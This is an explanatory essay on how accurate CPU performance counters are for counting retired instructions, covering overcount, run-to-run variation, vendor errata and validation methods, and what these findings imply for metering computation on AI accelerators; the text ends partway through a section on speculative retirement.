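# The accuracy of CPU performance counters and what it implies for metering AI accelerators

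## What does a processor counter measure, and what does its maker promise?

Most modern processors contain performance counters, hardware registers that count how many times a chosen event occurs inside the chip. The event might be completing an instruction, jumping to another part of the program, or failing to find data in the cache (the small, fast memory close to the processor's arithmetic units). Programmers use the counts mostly to find out why software runs slowly.

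People who work on AI governance have also proposed using performance counters to meter computation on accelerators, the GPUs, TPUs and similar chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training and use. Such a meter would give a regulator, a customer or someone else who relies on it a figure for how much computation a chip had done. A programmer looking for a slow loop can tolerate a small error in the count, but whether an error is acceptable in a meter depends on its size and direction. Accelerator makers have so far offered little information about their counters' accuracy. AMD's *MI300 and MI200 series performance counters and metrics* (2026), the reference page for two of its accelerator families, still lists even preliminary validation of the counters as "in progress". Independent testers have studied the counters in ordinary central processors (CPUs) for much longer, so those are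 the natural place to start.

### How software uses a counter

The performance monitoring unit (PMU) is the part of a processor that holds the counters and selects what they count. Each core has its own. Intel introduced performance monitoring with the Pentium, and the *Performance Monitoring* chapter in an older edition of its manual gives the purpose as tuning systems and compilers. *nanoBench* (Abel and Reineke, 2019), which presents a tool for measuring very short pieces of code, reports that recent Intel processors had three fixed counters, for completed instructions and two kinds of clock cycle, and between two and eight programmable ones. On some chips, the programmable counters could be set to count any of more than 200 events. Because there are far more events than counters, measuring many events requires running the program several times with different settings.

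Software selects an event by writing a number into a control register. According to Intel's *System Architecture Overview*, it does this with a system instruction called WRMSR. The number contains an event code and a mask that narrows the event. For example, on one older design in Intel's *Performance-Monitoring Events*, the hexadecimal code C0 selects all completed instructions when the mask is 00, only those that load from memory when it is 01, and only those that store to memory when it is 02.

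Reading the counter takes one further instruction. The operating system can always read the counter, and can let ordinary programs read it directly. Programmers usually read it before and after the code they want to measure and subtract. A modern processor executes instructions out of order, however, and may read the counter before the preceding instructions have finished, so Abel and Reineke put a barrier instruction on both sides of each reading. They also run two versions of the code, one with twice as many copies of it as the other, and take the difference so that the measurement overhead cancels out. These precautions matter little for a program of billions of instructions, but a measurement of five instructions can be meaningless without them.

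A counter can also interrupt the processor. AMD's current counters are 48 bits wide, so they return to zero after 2<sup>48</sup> events. If software loads a counter with 2<sup>48</sup> − 1,000,000, it overflows after a million events, and the PMU can then signal an interrupt. Profilers use this to sample where a program spends its time. The processor stops only after a delay, called skid, which matters a lot to tools that must stop a program at one exact instruction. Skid would matter less to a meter, which would mostly need the total count.

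### Which instructions, and whose?

"The number of instructions" turns out to have several meanings, and a short program shows them. The slides to Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2013), in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, contain one that executes exactly ten million instructions on an x86 processor (x86 is the instruction set that Intel and AMD processors share). Two instructions pad the total and one loads the number 4,999,997 into a register. A loop of two instructions then runs that many times, and three more instructions follow:

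2 + 1 + (2 × 4,999,997) + 3 = 10,000,000

Suppose that the two instructions in the loop are a subtraction, which takes one from the register, and a conditional jump, which goes back to the start of the loop unless the register has reached zero. The processor predicts where each jump will go, starts on the instructions there before the outcome is known, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. After nearly five million jumps back, it will almost certainly predict another, so on the last pass it begins an extra iteration that is not part of the program. Events that count instructions as they start are called speculative, and they will include some of this discarded work. Events that count retired instructions, those whose results have become final, exclude it.

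AMD's counter manual for the Family 1Ah processors (2024) labels nearly all instruction-cache events as speculative. Its formula for wasted effort is the number of operations sent for execution minus the number that retired, divided by the total number of available slots. A meter's designer has to decide whether to count discarded work, which consumes power and time but contributes nothing to the result.

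The processor also breaks many instructions into micro-ops, internal steps that differ from one chip design to the next, and some events count those. In the extended edition of their paper, Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2021) ran one hand-written test program of 226,990,030 instructions on a range of x86 machines. The average count of "retired" micro-ops ranged from about 10.6 billion on an AMD Phenom to about 14.3 billion on an Intel Core2. Much of the gap between instructions and micro-ops comes from string instructions, which can repeat an action thousands of times. The instruction event counts the whole repetition once, while the micro-op event counts every step. But the micro-op counts also differed by a third between machines, and individual runs on the Core2 differed from the average by up to 38,796.

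A timer also regularly interrupts the program so that the processor can run some of the operating system's own code. In defining the retired-instruction event for its Xeon 6 server processors, Intel notes that counting continues during hardware interrupts and inside the routines that handle them, so an unfiltered total includes both the program's instructions and the operating system's. The PMU can separate the two by counting only in user mode, where ordinary programs run, or only in kernel mode, where the core of the operating system runs.

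Processor counters cannot tell software threads apart, as Zaparanuks, Jovic and Hauswirth point out in *Accuracy of Performance Counter Measurements*. The operating system keeps a separate count for each program by saving the counter values when it pauses the program and restoring them when the program resumes. A per-program count therefore depends partly on software, which is a problem if the party being measured controls that software.

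An instruction count can include code that the programmer didn't write. A C program whose main function is empty still executes more than 500,000 instructions, according to Abel and Reineke, and the figure varies significantly from run to run. Nothing is necessarily wrong with the counter, because the number of instructions executed really does change. Weaver and colleagues avoid the problem by writing in assembly language, which lets them choose every instruction and keep out library code.

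### Overcount and nondeterminism

Because the program is controlled this tightly, a wrong total suggests an error in the counter. Weaver and colleagues sort these errors into two kinds. Overcount is a repeatable excess over the true number of events, which can happen when the hardware counts some instruction twice. Nondeterminism means that identical runs of a program give different values.

The invented figures below are for a program of exactly 10,000,000 instructions. The first and third processors count one type of instruction twice, and the program has 400 instructions of that type. On the second and third processors, unpredictable interruptions add a few counts to some runs.

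| Invented example | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with overcount only | 10,000,400 | 10,000,400 | 10,000,400 |
| Processor with nondeterminism only | 10,000,001 | 10,000,003 | 10,000,000 |
| Processor with both | 10,000,401 | 10,000,403 | 10,000,400 |

The first processor has the larger error but looks more trustworthy because its three runs agree. Repeating a measurement reveals nondeterminism but not overcounting, which shows up only when the count is compared with a true value from another source. The owner of the first processor also can't correct future counts by subtracting 400, because the excess depends on how often the double-counted instruction runs, and another program may run it a million times or not at all.

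How much each error matters depends on how the count is used. A tool that has to find the same point in a program again on the same machine can tolerate a steady excess of 400, since the excess will be there next time, but it can't tolerate the variation of one or three. When someone compares totals from two different machines, a systematic excess on one side matters more than small random additions, which hardly change the result. Metering AI computation looks more like this second case, at least as long as nobody is trying to inflate the random additions.

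### Which counts have a right answer?

Measuring a counter's error requires knowing the true count, and for most events an outsider cannot know it. The number of cache misses in a run depends on the size of the cache, its rule for discarding old data, what other programs have left in it and the timing of everything else in the machine. Chip makers publish only part of this, so if a counter reports 31,207 misses, nobody outside the company can work out from the program that the correct count was 31,190. The same is true of clock cycles and of any event affected by speculative execution.

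Retired instructions are different because the instruction set determines their number. Given the same input, a program that does not depend on the time, memory addresses or outside data takes the same path through its code on every x86 processor. Otherwise, as Weaver and colleagues observe, the processors would not be compatible with one another. One can therefore calculate the correct count from the code, as with the ten-million-instruction program. The same holds for retired branches, loads and stores.

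Weaver and colleagues look for events that meet three conditions: the chip's internal design does not change the value from run to run, a reader can work out the expected value from the code, and the event occurs often enough to be useful. On two of their machines, the counters for multiplications and divisions gave identical values in every run, but these events are of little practical use because ordinary programs contain too few of those instructions.

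Intel also calls some events "architectural", meaning that they behave consistently across different chip designs, so software can rely on finding them. The term describes what an event means. It does not guarantee that the event's value is exact or give an outsider a way to work out that value.

### What Intel and AMD commit themselves to

Weaver and colleagues write that processor vendors "make no guarantees about determinism or counter accuracy" and that users must find the limitations by experiment. The vendors' own documents mostly support this.

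Intel is the more explicit of the two makers. Its current manuals refer readers to an online reference for the events, where Intel, as of June 2026, describes the counter values as "approximate and believed to be useful as relative guides for tuning software". The caution applies to the whole reference, with no exception for retired instructions, and Intel printed nearly the same sentence in an older edition of its system programming manual. Intel gives no figure for "approximate", so a reader cannot tell whether it means one part in a billion or ten per cent, or whether two identical runs should give the same count.

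Intel also says that it documents known discrepancies where applicable. In the entry for one old cache event, Intel says that the count is two cycles too low for certain accesses and concludes, "Count value not precise, but still useful." Weaver and colleagues report that the effect of interrupts on instruction counts was undocumented when they first described it but has since appeared in some vendor documentation. Users can therefore learn of some limitations from documentation as well as from experiments.

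The introduction to AMD's 2024 counter manual has no caution like Intel's. The legal notice at the front disclaims any warranty that the document is accurate or that the hardware is fit for a particular purpose, but this is standard text and has little to do with counters. The entry for retired instructions is a single line that defines the count as the number of instructions retired and gives no tolerance.

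AMD's manual defines retired branches as every change in the flow of control, including exceptions and interrupts. A branch count that rises with each interrupt is therefore correct by AMD's definition, even though it no longer matches the number of branches in the program. For floating-point operations, AMD tells users to join two counters into one "for accurate results", because an ordinary counter can add at most 15 per clock cycle and some of these events need more. This implies that users who follow the instruction will get an accurate count, but AMD again does not quantify the accuracy.

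The nearest thing to a commitment to accuracy is an erratum in AMD's (2003) revision guide for an early Athlon processor. The guide says that in normal operation the processor "should count all x86 instructions when programmed to do so". It then lists some instructions that the counter always missed and others that it missed only under certain data dependencies, so counters can err low as well as high. By filing this as an erratum, AMD accepted that a correct count exists and that its chip did not produce it. That goes further than calling all values approximate, but falls well short of a guarantee.

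Weaver and colleagues are right about guarantees, because neither company states a maximum error for retired instructions in these documents, and Arm's architecture manual also allows some inaccuracy without setting a limit. Their second claim, that only experiment reveals the limitations, is somewhat too strong. Intel's one-sentence caution covers hundreds of events, from cache statistics that no outsider can check to instruction counts that anyone can check with a short assembly program, so it isn't evidence that every counter is poor. The instruction counts may well be much more accurate than "approximate" suggests.

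## How is a counter checked, and how far off have counters been?

A tester can check a counter's instruction count by working out the true number from the code of a simple program, having a software tool count instructions as a larger program runs, or simulating the processor. Most tests of x86 processors have used the first two methods because accurate simulators of commercial chips are hard to find.

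### Programs with a known count

The ten-million-instruction program in the slides by Weaver and colleagues is a very simple test. Two padding instructions set registers to zero, and the final three instructions set the program's exit status, select the operating system's exit service and call it. The processor completes the loop's conditional jump even on the last pass, when it does not go back to the start, so every pass contributes exactly two instructions and the total is exactly ten million. If a counter restricted to user mode reads 10,000,012, twelve of those counts did not come from the program.

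They may not have come from a hardware fault either. In June 2009 Weaver ran a one-million-instruction version of the loop on an old AMD Athlon. The measuring tool pfmon reported 1,000,002 instructions. On the same machine perf, then a new tool for Linux, reported 1,240,849, 1,257,312 and 1,242,313 in successive runs. The Linux developer Molnar (2009) replied in *performance counter 20% error finding retired instruction count* that perf by default also counted the kernel's work in creating the process, loading the program and handling page faults, which occur when a program touches memory that the operating system has not yet mapped. His own run with user-mode counting gave 1,002,106, so the kernel's work accounted for nearly all of the apparent 24% error. He attributed the remaining 2,100 or so extra instructions to the code that prepares a program to start.

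A loop like this also can't reveal errors in counting the instructions it leaves out. Weaver and colleagues therefore wrote the much larger test mentioned earlier, with 226,990,030 instructions. They tried to include most kinds of x86 instruction, with many combinations of data size and memory addressing method. They didn't use compiled programs because compilers rarely use the full range of instructions, and because the correct count would depend on the compiler. The test repeats sections of code many thousands of times, so that an error of one count per instruction becomes large enough to notice. When a total was wrong, they disabled part of the program and ran it again to see whether the excess remained, repeating this until they found the instruction responsible.

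They ran the test ten times on each of eleven x86 machines (though their list names thirteen), ranging from Intel's Pentium D of 2005 to its Haswell of 2013 and including several AMD chips. The machines ran different versions of Linux, but changing the version on one machine did not change the user-mode totals. On every x86 machine in their summary, the count of retired instructions was both nondeterministic and too high. They omit the totals for that event because, they say, the size of the error depends on the arbitrary mix of instructions in the test. The test is therefore good for finding which instructions a processor miscounts, but it can't measure how large the error would be in an ordinary program. It can also miss errors in instructions it doesn't contain. The code is public, and Weaver's project page, *Deterministic Performance Counter Work*, describes an effort to generate such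 tests automatically.

A tester can sometimes detect an error without knowing the true count. Weaver (2013) used perf to take the same instruction count five times in a single test run. Four of the readings were 227,010,687 and the fifth was 227,000,723. The gap of 9,964 is only about 0.004%, but it shows that at least one reading was wrong.

### The cost of reading the counter

Software has to run instructions to read a counter, and these can end up in the count. Zaparanuks and colleagues measured this error by taking two readings with no test instructions between them, so any result above zero came from the measurement itself. They took more than 170,000 measurements on three processors, a Pentium D, a Core 2 Duo and an Athlon 64 X2, using several tools that give programs access to the counters.

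With each piece of software used in the best way, the median error ranged from 37 to 236 instructions in user mode, and from 163 to 844 with kernel instructions included. Poor choices led to much larger errors, and some configurations added over 10,000 instructions. The reasons were not always easy to foresee. For one method of measurement on the Core 2 Duo, also reading the counter that tracks time cut the median error from 1,698 instructions to 109.5, because without it the library had to read the counters through the operating system instead of using its faster method.

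Zaparanuks and colleagues tested whether the error grew with the length of the measurement by using a loop that executes 1 + 3*n* instructions for *n* passes. When they counted only user-mode instructions, the error barely grew. On the Athlon, one of the tools added about 0.4 instructions per million passes. When they included kernel instructions, the count for a million passes on the Core 2 Duo was roughly 2,500 higher than the expected 3,000,001, an error of about 0.08%. They attributed this to interrupts, which occur more times during a longer run.

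The hardware correctly counted these extra instructions, which all ran but did not belong to the program under test. A meter that took one reading an hour could ignore a few thousand of them, because a processor core can complete billions of instructions every second. The error that grows with running time matters more, because a longer measurement does not reduce it as a share of the total, but counting only user-mode instructions mostly avoids it.

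Clock cycle counts varied much more, and the correct count can't be worked out from the code. On the Pentium D, Zaparanuks and colleagues measured between 1.5 million and 4 million cycles for a million passes through the same loop.

### Tools that count instructions in software

A program of 40 billion instructions is too long to count by hand, but dynamic binary instrumentation tools can count its instructions by inserting counting code as it runs. Weaver and colleagues tried three of these tools, Pin, Valgrind and Qemu, on their hand-counted test. After they changed how Pin handled one type of instruction, its counts matched the expected values exactly. This is a good reason to trust Pin on larger programs, at least for the kinds of instruction in the test. They could not fully evaluate Valgrind, which did not support many of the rarer instructions, and Qemu worked only with extensive modifications.

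A tool can also change the behavior of the program it measures. *Can Hardware Performance Counters be Trusted?* (Weaver and McKee, 2008) describes two cases. A program called art repeatedly divides a number until it falls below a limit. The x86 processors in the study did this arithmetic with 80 bits of precision, while Valgrind used 64. The lower precision dropped the last few digits, so the number reached the limit sooner and art finished after far fewer instructions, still with the right answer. Another program, dealII, never finished under Valgrind because it could stop only at a value too small for 64 bits to represent. A tester who treated Valgrind's count for art as correct would have wrongly concluded that the hardware had a large overcount.

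Instrumentation tools also need memory for their own code and may move the program's data to make room, which causes some programs to follow a different execution path. Because the inserted code slows the program down and fills the caches, the tools can't provide a true count of cycles or cache misses on the real machine.

Pin needed a change in how it counts string instructions with the rep prefix, which makes the processor repeat them. When one of these instructions copies a thousand bytes, the hardware counts one retired instruction, but all three tools originally counted a thousand.

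Weaver and McKee calculated how much difference this could make in SPEC CPU 2000 and 2006, two standard sets of real programs for comparing processors. Counting every repetition would have added 443 billion instructions, or 15.7%, to one video-encoding run and 21.7% to one run of the gcc compiler. They changed the tools to count the whole repetition as one instruction, as the hardware manuals do. Intel likewise defines its retired-instruction event for one family of Atom processors so that an instruction made of several micro-ops counts once, when its last micro-op retires.

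Both counts are accurate, but they use different units. Someone measuring how much work a processor has done might well prefer the tools' original method, since copying a thousand bytes is more work than copying one. But the choice of unit can change the total by a fifth, far more than any hardware error that Weaver and McKee found in retired instructions. If the parties to a metering agreement hadn't settled the unit, they could report very different but correct totals from the same run.

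### Simulators

A simulator is a program that imitates the processor, cycle by cycle in the most detailed versions. In principle it could give the correct number of cache misses or clock cycles, which hand counts and instrumentation tools cannot. Zaparanuks and colleagues considered using simulators for their three processors but found that no accurate ones were generally available. Outsiders have to build simulators from whatever chip makers publish, and the resulting simulators are slow and may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

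Checking counters against simulators can also be circular, because researchers often check their simulators against performance counters. Weaver and colleagues list checking simulators among the main uses for reliable counts. When a simulator and a counter disagree, the comparison alone can't show which is wrong.

Weaver and McKee describe an early test in which Korn, Teller and Castillo compared the counters of a MIPS R12000 processor with estimates from a simulator and reported errors of up to 25%. Later authors often cite this work as a reason to be careful with counters, but the 25% figure was for decoded instructions, a count that can include work the processor later discards. The test did not cover the count of completed instructions. For that count, Weaver and McKee cite an early study by Maxwell and colleagues that found errors of less than 1% on a Pentium III, though only in very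 short test programs.

### The same programs on nine machines

Weaver and McKee tested the counts on full-sized programs. They ran the SPEC programs on nine x86 machines, from a Pentium Pro to a Core 2 and including two AMD processors. They used identical program files on every machine, with all library code built in, so each program's instruction count should have been the same on all nine. They took at least seven measurements for nearly every combination of program, input and machine.

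Disagreement between the counts, measured as their standard deviation divided by their average (the coefficient of variation), reached 1.07% for SPEC 2000 and 0.41% for SPEC 2006 before any corrections. After the corrections, it fell below 0.0006% for every SPEC 2000 program and below 0.002% for every SPEC 2006 program.

The largest correction to the counters removed an error on the Pentium 4, which counted one type of instruction twice and so added 2.44% to the total for a graphics program called mesa. A further correction allowed for timer interrupts. Other corrections reduced variation in the programs, which would have made even a perfect counter give different totals. Two of the programs use memory addresses as keys in a lookup table, so the number of instructions they need to find an entry depends on where the operating system places their data. Linux randomizes this placement for security,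 so Weaver and McKee turned the randomization off. They also fixed the total size of the settings that the system passes to each program at 422 bytes, because changing the size moves the data that comes after the settings.

An error of 0.002% would probably be negligible for a meter, although Weaver and McKee point out that a billion instructions is a small percentage of a three-trillion-instruction program and may still matter to someone studying one part of it. The correction needed to get the error that low is a more serious problem for a meter. Weaver and McKee used a modified Valgrind to count how many times each program executed the instruction that the Pentium 4 double-counted. To do the same, someone relying on a meter would have to rerun the customer's program under an instrumentation tool.

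Agreement between machines is also weaker evidence than agreement with a known count, because the machines may share a flaw. The Pentium III, Core Duo and Core 2 often counted too many instructions, and Weaver and McKee suspect this is because the three share a basic design. The 32-bit Athlon often counted too few. Counts for several programs still varied for reasons Weaver and McKee could not explain.

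### Small spread, large offset

Weaver and colleagues later compared a Core2 counter with Pin on 48 combinations of program and input from SPEC 2000. They turned off address randomization and adjusted the measured totals. Four of the results show the range:

| Program | Pin's count | Counter's count | Variation between runs | Difference from Pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 179.art.470 | 41,559,174,782 | 41,815,556,622 | ±70 | 256,381,840 (0.6%) |
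| 253.perlbmk.diffmail | 30,233,369,642 | 30,339,690,700 | ±164 | 106,321,058 (0.35%) |
| 181.mcf | 47,176,435,708 | 47,178,182,387 | ±41 | 1,746,679 (0.004%) |
| 168.wupwise | 360,553,377,202 | 360,553,378,908 | ±175 | 1,706 (0.0000005%) |

The counter's result for art was more than 256 million above Pin's, even though its variation between runs was among the smallest in the set. The spread was 70 in nearly 42 billion, or less than two parts in a billion. The offset from Pin was over three million times as large.

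The counter gave a higher count than Pin in all 48 cases, although the difference was 0.1% or less in most of them. The largest variation between runs was only 711 counts.

Weaver and colleagues say they are still investigating the large divergences, but that some seem to come from the programs, so the Core2 counter may not overcount by as much as 0.6%. They suspect that two standard library functions, malloc, which allocates memory, and strlen, which finds the length of a piece of text, do different amounts of work from run to run. If so, the program may have executed a different number of instructions under Pin than it did on its own.

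They also counted retired stores, the completed instructions that write to memory, which their hand-written test had shown the Core2 to count exactly. For art, the store counter and Pin both gave 3,792,351,365. If the program ran an extra 256 million instructions outside Pin, none of them wrote to memory. Those instructions could have come from a function like strlen, which mainly reads, but not from more of the program's ordinary work if that work includes stores. The instruction counter may instead have counted some type of non-store instruction twice.

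The nine-machine study is evidence against this. It included a Core 2 running a different 32-bit build of art. If that machine's count had been 0.6% too high while the other eight agreed, the coefficient of variation would have been about 0.2%, hundreds of times more than Weaver and McKee found after their corrections. So the Core 2 is unlikely to overcount every build of art by that much. The offset could still come from particular instructions in the newer build, or from the way the program runs under Pin.

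But changes in the program can't easily explain all of the results. For facerec, the store counter was 67 million above Pin, while the instruction counter was only about 20 million above it. Every store is part of an instruction, so extra code should have raised the instruction count by at least as much, unless some instructions counted as several stores each. Pin and the hardware may also have counted different things as stores. The 0.6% is best treated as the largest unexplained disagreement between two methods, one of which may be right.

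### Events with no known count

For most events that a modern processor can count, testers have no hand count or instrumentation tool to compare with. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) checks such events against one another instead. Some events can occur only in certain combinations, so their counts must satisfy certain rules if the tester has understood the hardware correctly.

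One of their examples concerns memory addresses. A program uses virtual addresses, which the processor has to translate into physical ones. If it has no recent translation stored, it looks one up in a series of tables, a process called a page walk. A small cache stores part of the route through the tables. Researchers had generally assumed that the processor checks this cache exactly once per walk. If so, misses in this cache can't outnumber walks, so 1,000 walks, for example, couldn't produce 1,200 misses.

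On Intel's Haswell, the measured counts sometimes broke this rule, so either a counter or the assumption behind the rule was wrong. Lindsay and colleagues compared several related events and concluded that the assumption was probably wrong. The processor seems to check the cache before the walk begins and then sometimes merge the request with another or abandon it, which adds a miss without adding a walk.

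CounterPoint automates this kind of reasoning. The user describes the paths a micro-op can take through the hardware and which counters increase along each path. CounterPoint works out every combination of counter values the description allows, then compares these with the range of values consistent with the measurements. If the two do not overlap, the description and the counts can't both be right, and CounterPoint reports which rules the counts break.

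The measurements are noisy because there are far more events than counters, so the software switches between events during the run and estimates what it missed. In one of the Haswell tests, once 19 events were sharing the counters, Lindsay and colleagues could no longer tell with 99% confidence whether the counts broke a particular rule. CounterPoint reduces this problem by taking into account that related events tend to rise and fall together.

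Checking that counts are consistent with each other is still a weaker test than comparing them with a known count. If the hardware failed to record one page walk in ten, the recorded number of walks could easily remain above the number of cache misses, and the counts would pass the consistency check.

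## Why does a counter miscount?

Whenever an instruction retires, the PMU checks whether it belongs to the event that software selected. Many of the repeatable errors arise at this step. Weaver and colleagues suspect that the circuit that sorts instructions into types lacks some of the conditions it needs, so it counts some instructions several times and misses others.

### Misclassified and double-counted instructions

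Intel's Nehalem processors overcounted retired conditional branches. Every x86 instruction contains a code that identifies its operation. When the code begins with the byte 0F, the next byte is needed to identify the operation. Conditional branches can begin this way, but so do many unrelated instructions, and Nehalem counted some of these as conditional branches. They included some of the MMX and SSE instructions that do arithmetic on several numbers at once. The error would be tiny for a program that uses few such instructions but could be very large for one that uses many, such as a video encoder. The Westmere processors that followed counted conditional branches exactly in the same test.

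Other mistakes are harder to guess from the event's name. The cpuid instruction, which reports the processor's features, counts as a branch on the Core2 and as a store on Nehalem and Westmere, although it neither jumps nor writes to memory. Some events miss instructions. Nehalem's load event leaves out three instructions that add packed integers, even when they fetch one of the numbers from memory. Intel has acknowledged some errors of this kind. According to erratum BU4 in an older Intel *Specification Update*, a list of a processor's known faults, an event for retired SSE instructions may also count other types of instruction, and Intel identifies no workaround.

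On the Pentium 4, Weaver and McKee had to correct for fldcw, an instruction that changes the settings of the floating-point unit. The processor counted it twice, which could noticeably inflate a program's total because programs often used it when converting floating-point numbers to integers. The Pentium D offered two events for retired instructions. The older one overcounted fldcw and eight other instructions, but hardware interrupts hardly affected it. Interrupts did affect the newer one, as they do the instruction counters on other x86 processors. Users had to choose between an error that depended on the program and one that depended on what else the machine was doing.

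Some totals look wrong because the event counts micro-ops. On the Pentium D, an instruction that restores the full state of the floating-point unit can add 23 or 26 to the count of loads. The count for rep movs, which copies a block of memory, follows an odd rule. Weaver and colleagues found that the processor moves 64 bytes at a time and then copies the remainder one byte at a time, so that copying *n* bytes gives

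loads = 4 × (number of whole 64-byte blocks in *n*) + (bytes left over)

Copying 1,024 bytes takes 16 blocks and adds 64 loads. Copying 1,023 bytes takes 15 blocks, which add 60 loads, and leaves 63 bytes that add one load each, for a total of 123, nearly twice as many. The count may accurately record what the hardware did, but it is a poor measure of how much data the program copied. Sandy Bridge's load event also counts micro-ops, and Intel renamed the event for the next two designs to make this clearer.

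### Errata in newer processors

According to Intel, an erratum in its Skylake processors may make the counts of retired instructions and retired branches too high. O'Callahan came across it while working on rr, a debugger that records a program's run and uses performance counters to replay it exactly (*Skylake Erratum Affecting rr*, 2016). Both counts may be too high when a program uses a vector instruction that skips some of its elements, or when it uses string instructions to copy or fill memory while the processor's fast mode for them is on. Exceptions from a feature that checks memory bounds may also raise the count of branches, but not of instructions. The string instructions are probably the most important case, because programs copy and clear memory so often. Intel doesn't give the size of the error.

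In O'Callahan's tests, the overcount appeared only when he configured more than one counter for the same task. If this is true in general, adding a second event to a measurement can change the result for the first. Someone who always measured the same two events might get consistent totals, then get a different total for one event after dropping the other, even though the program hadn't changed.

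More recent processors have similar faults. Intel (2025) lists five problems with performance events on its Core Ultra Series 2 processors. Two of them affect the count of retired branches. The counter misses a call instruction whose destination is the next instruction, and it overcounts "certain types of branch and complex instructions". An event for vector multiplications may also undercount. Of the five problems, this one is closest to the arithmetic that a compute meter would need to measure. Intel has no plans to fix any of them. None of the five concerns the total number of retired instructions, which is mildly encouraging, but the list covers only known errors.

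AMD's Zen 5 processors have faulty events as well. In *perf vendor events amd*, Das (2025), an AMD engineer, proposed removing several of them from the list that perf offers its users. One of the errata is titled "PMCx078 Counts Incorrectly in Unpredictable Ways", and for another, on instruction-cache accesses, AMD says that no fix is planned. The affected events concern caches, address translation and sampling, and none counts retired instructions. Ian Rogers, who also works on perf, asked to keep the cache events and add a warning to their descriptions. Das replied that users who didn't read the description couldn't know that a figure was unreliable, but he eventually agreed that labels naming the errata would be a good start. Someone who relies on a compute meter could have the same problem if the meter reported a number without its warning.

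AMD's erratum 1054 is titled "Instructions Retired Performance Counter May Be Inaccurate". Linux's policy was to turn on a dedicated instruction counter only on chips without the fault, and *Fix workaround for erratum 1054* (Das, 2025) was still correcting how the kernel did this in April 2025. Owners of affected chips often have few options. For example, when an early Athlon missed some instructions, AMD suggested gathering instruction counts on a version of the processor without the problem.

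### Interrupts and page faults

The variable errors mostly come from activity outside the program. On most x86 processors, each hardware interrupt adds one to the count of retired instructions, even when the PMU is set to count only in user mode. cfiddle's *Accessing Performance Counters*, a programming guide that summarizes the Linux manual, advises care with retired instructions because of "hardware interrupt counts".

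The timer is usually the most common source of interrupts. Suppose it interrupts a core 250 times a second while a program completes three billion instructions a second. In an hour, the timer adds 900,000 to a true count of 10.8 trillion, an error of less than one part in ten million. Even if a busy network card raised the rate to 100,000 interrupts a second, the error would be only about 0.003%. The exact error is unpredictable, however, because the number of interrupts depends on how long the program takes and what other devices are doing.

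Each page fault also adds one to the instruction count. The number of page faults is more predictable than the number of interrupts, but it still depends on the operating system and on other programs. Page faults can matter more in short programs, which set up their memory and then finish almost at once. In the comparison with Pin by Weaver and colleagues, three runs of the program vortex executed only about 162,000 instructions each, and the hardware counted 111 more than Pin each time, an excess of about 0.07%. A run that short would meet very few timer interrupts, so page faults are a plausible cause. The hardware's store counts were slightly below Pin's, which fits this explanation because page faults do not add to the Core2's count of stores.

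A few other events produce similar extra counts. Linux used to delay saving the floating-point registers until another program needed them, so a program's first floating-point instruction could send the processor into the kernel and add one to the total. Some floating-point exceptions also add one. Weaver and colleagues class these as overcounts because a tester can predict them from the program.

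### Why would an interrupt add an instruction?

When an interrupt arrives, the processor switches to kernel mode, and the user-mode counter should stop. The kernel handles the device or timer, then runs the iret (interrupt return) instruction to resume the program. This instruction is part of the kernel's code, but it starts in kernel mode and finishes in user mode.

Weaver and colleagues think the extra count comes from iret, the instruction that returns from the interrupt handler to the program. They credit the idea to a Twitter discussion around 2020. According to the x86 specialist Agner Fog, the processor breaks iret into four micro-ops. Some of these probably retire in kernel mode and the rest after the switch to user mode, when the user-mode counter is running again. The counter would then include one instruction that the program never ran. If so, an interrupt handler would add only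 one count to the program's total, even if it were thousands of instructions long.

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the debugger rr, gives a different explanation for miscounts at page faults. It says that the processor restarts the instruction that triggered the fault and counts it twice. If a program tries to write to a page that the operating system has not yet mapped, the instruction cannot finish, so the kernel maps the page and the program tries the instruction again. An earlier paper on rr, *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016), describes an ideal counter as one that would count such an instruction only once.

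The interrupt-return hypothesis covers page faults, hardware interrupts and other exceptions that pass through the kernel. Restarting can account for page faults but not for most hardware interrupts, because the processor normally finishes an instruction before it responds to a device, which leaves nothing to restart. If both effects occurred on the same chip, a page fault would add two instructions, but Weaver and colleagues report only one. O'Callahan and colleagues do not apply their restart explanation to every case. They say that the transition out of a hardware interrupt adds to a program's count of all retired branches, which is close to Weaver's account.

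Counts of other events mostly support the interrupt return instruction, iret, as the cause of the overcount. An iret is not a conditional branch, so it should not add to the count of retired conditional branches, and on several Intel designs interrupts and page faults do not change that count. An iret does not write to memory either, and the Core2's store count was exact. If the Core2 counted interrupted instructions twice, page faults caused by writes should have raised that count. Intel also acknowledges, in erratum BU52 of the older *Specification Update*, that the retired-instruction event may overcount iret "under certain conditions", but does not specify the conditions or say whether the excess appears in user mode.

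Some results are harder to explain this way. On Nehalem and Westmere, interrupts and page faults add to the count of stores. The processor writes the program's return address to memory when an interrupt begins, and the counter may include those writes, but that would be a separate effect from the iret. Some counters also seem to count restarted work. On the Core2, page faults disturbed the count of conditional branches, but hardware interrupts did not. The event that Weaver and colleagues used there counts branches when they execute, so it could include branches that the processor began after the faulting instruction and later had to repeat. The Pentium D's older instruction event was otherwise unaffected by hardware interrupts, but it recorded an extra count when an interrupt forced a string instruction to restart.

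The interrupt return is therefore the better general explanation for miscounts of retired instructions, but it remains a hypothesis. *Deterministic Performance Counter Work* still calls it the "current theory". To test it directly, the kernel would have to read the user-mode counter just before the interrupt-return instruction (`iret`), and the program would have to read the counter again just after.

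The additions from one type of interrupt are especially hard to track. This interrupt puts the processor into system management mode, in which the computer's firmware can take over from the operating system. O'Callahan and colleagues report that leaving this mode adds to the program's branch count, and that even the kernel cannot detect that the interrupt occurred.

### Discarded work that stays in the count

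Retired instructions are supposed to be final, but some AMD processors can undo instructions they have already retired. This happens after atomic instructions, which programs use to update memory shared between cores. For example, if two cores each add one to the same number, atomic instructions ensure that neither addition is lost. A conservatively designed processor holds back later instructions until the atomic instruction has written its result.

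*Speculative retirement of post-lock instructions* (Achenbach, Bamford and colleagues, 2018), an AMD patent, describes a way to reduce that wait by letting the atomic instruction and those after it retire before the write is complete. Developers outside AMD know the feature on Zen processors as SpecLockMap. If the speculation fails, perhaps because another core has interfered with the same memory, the processor returns to its earlier state and runs the instructions again.

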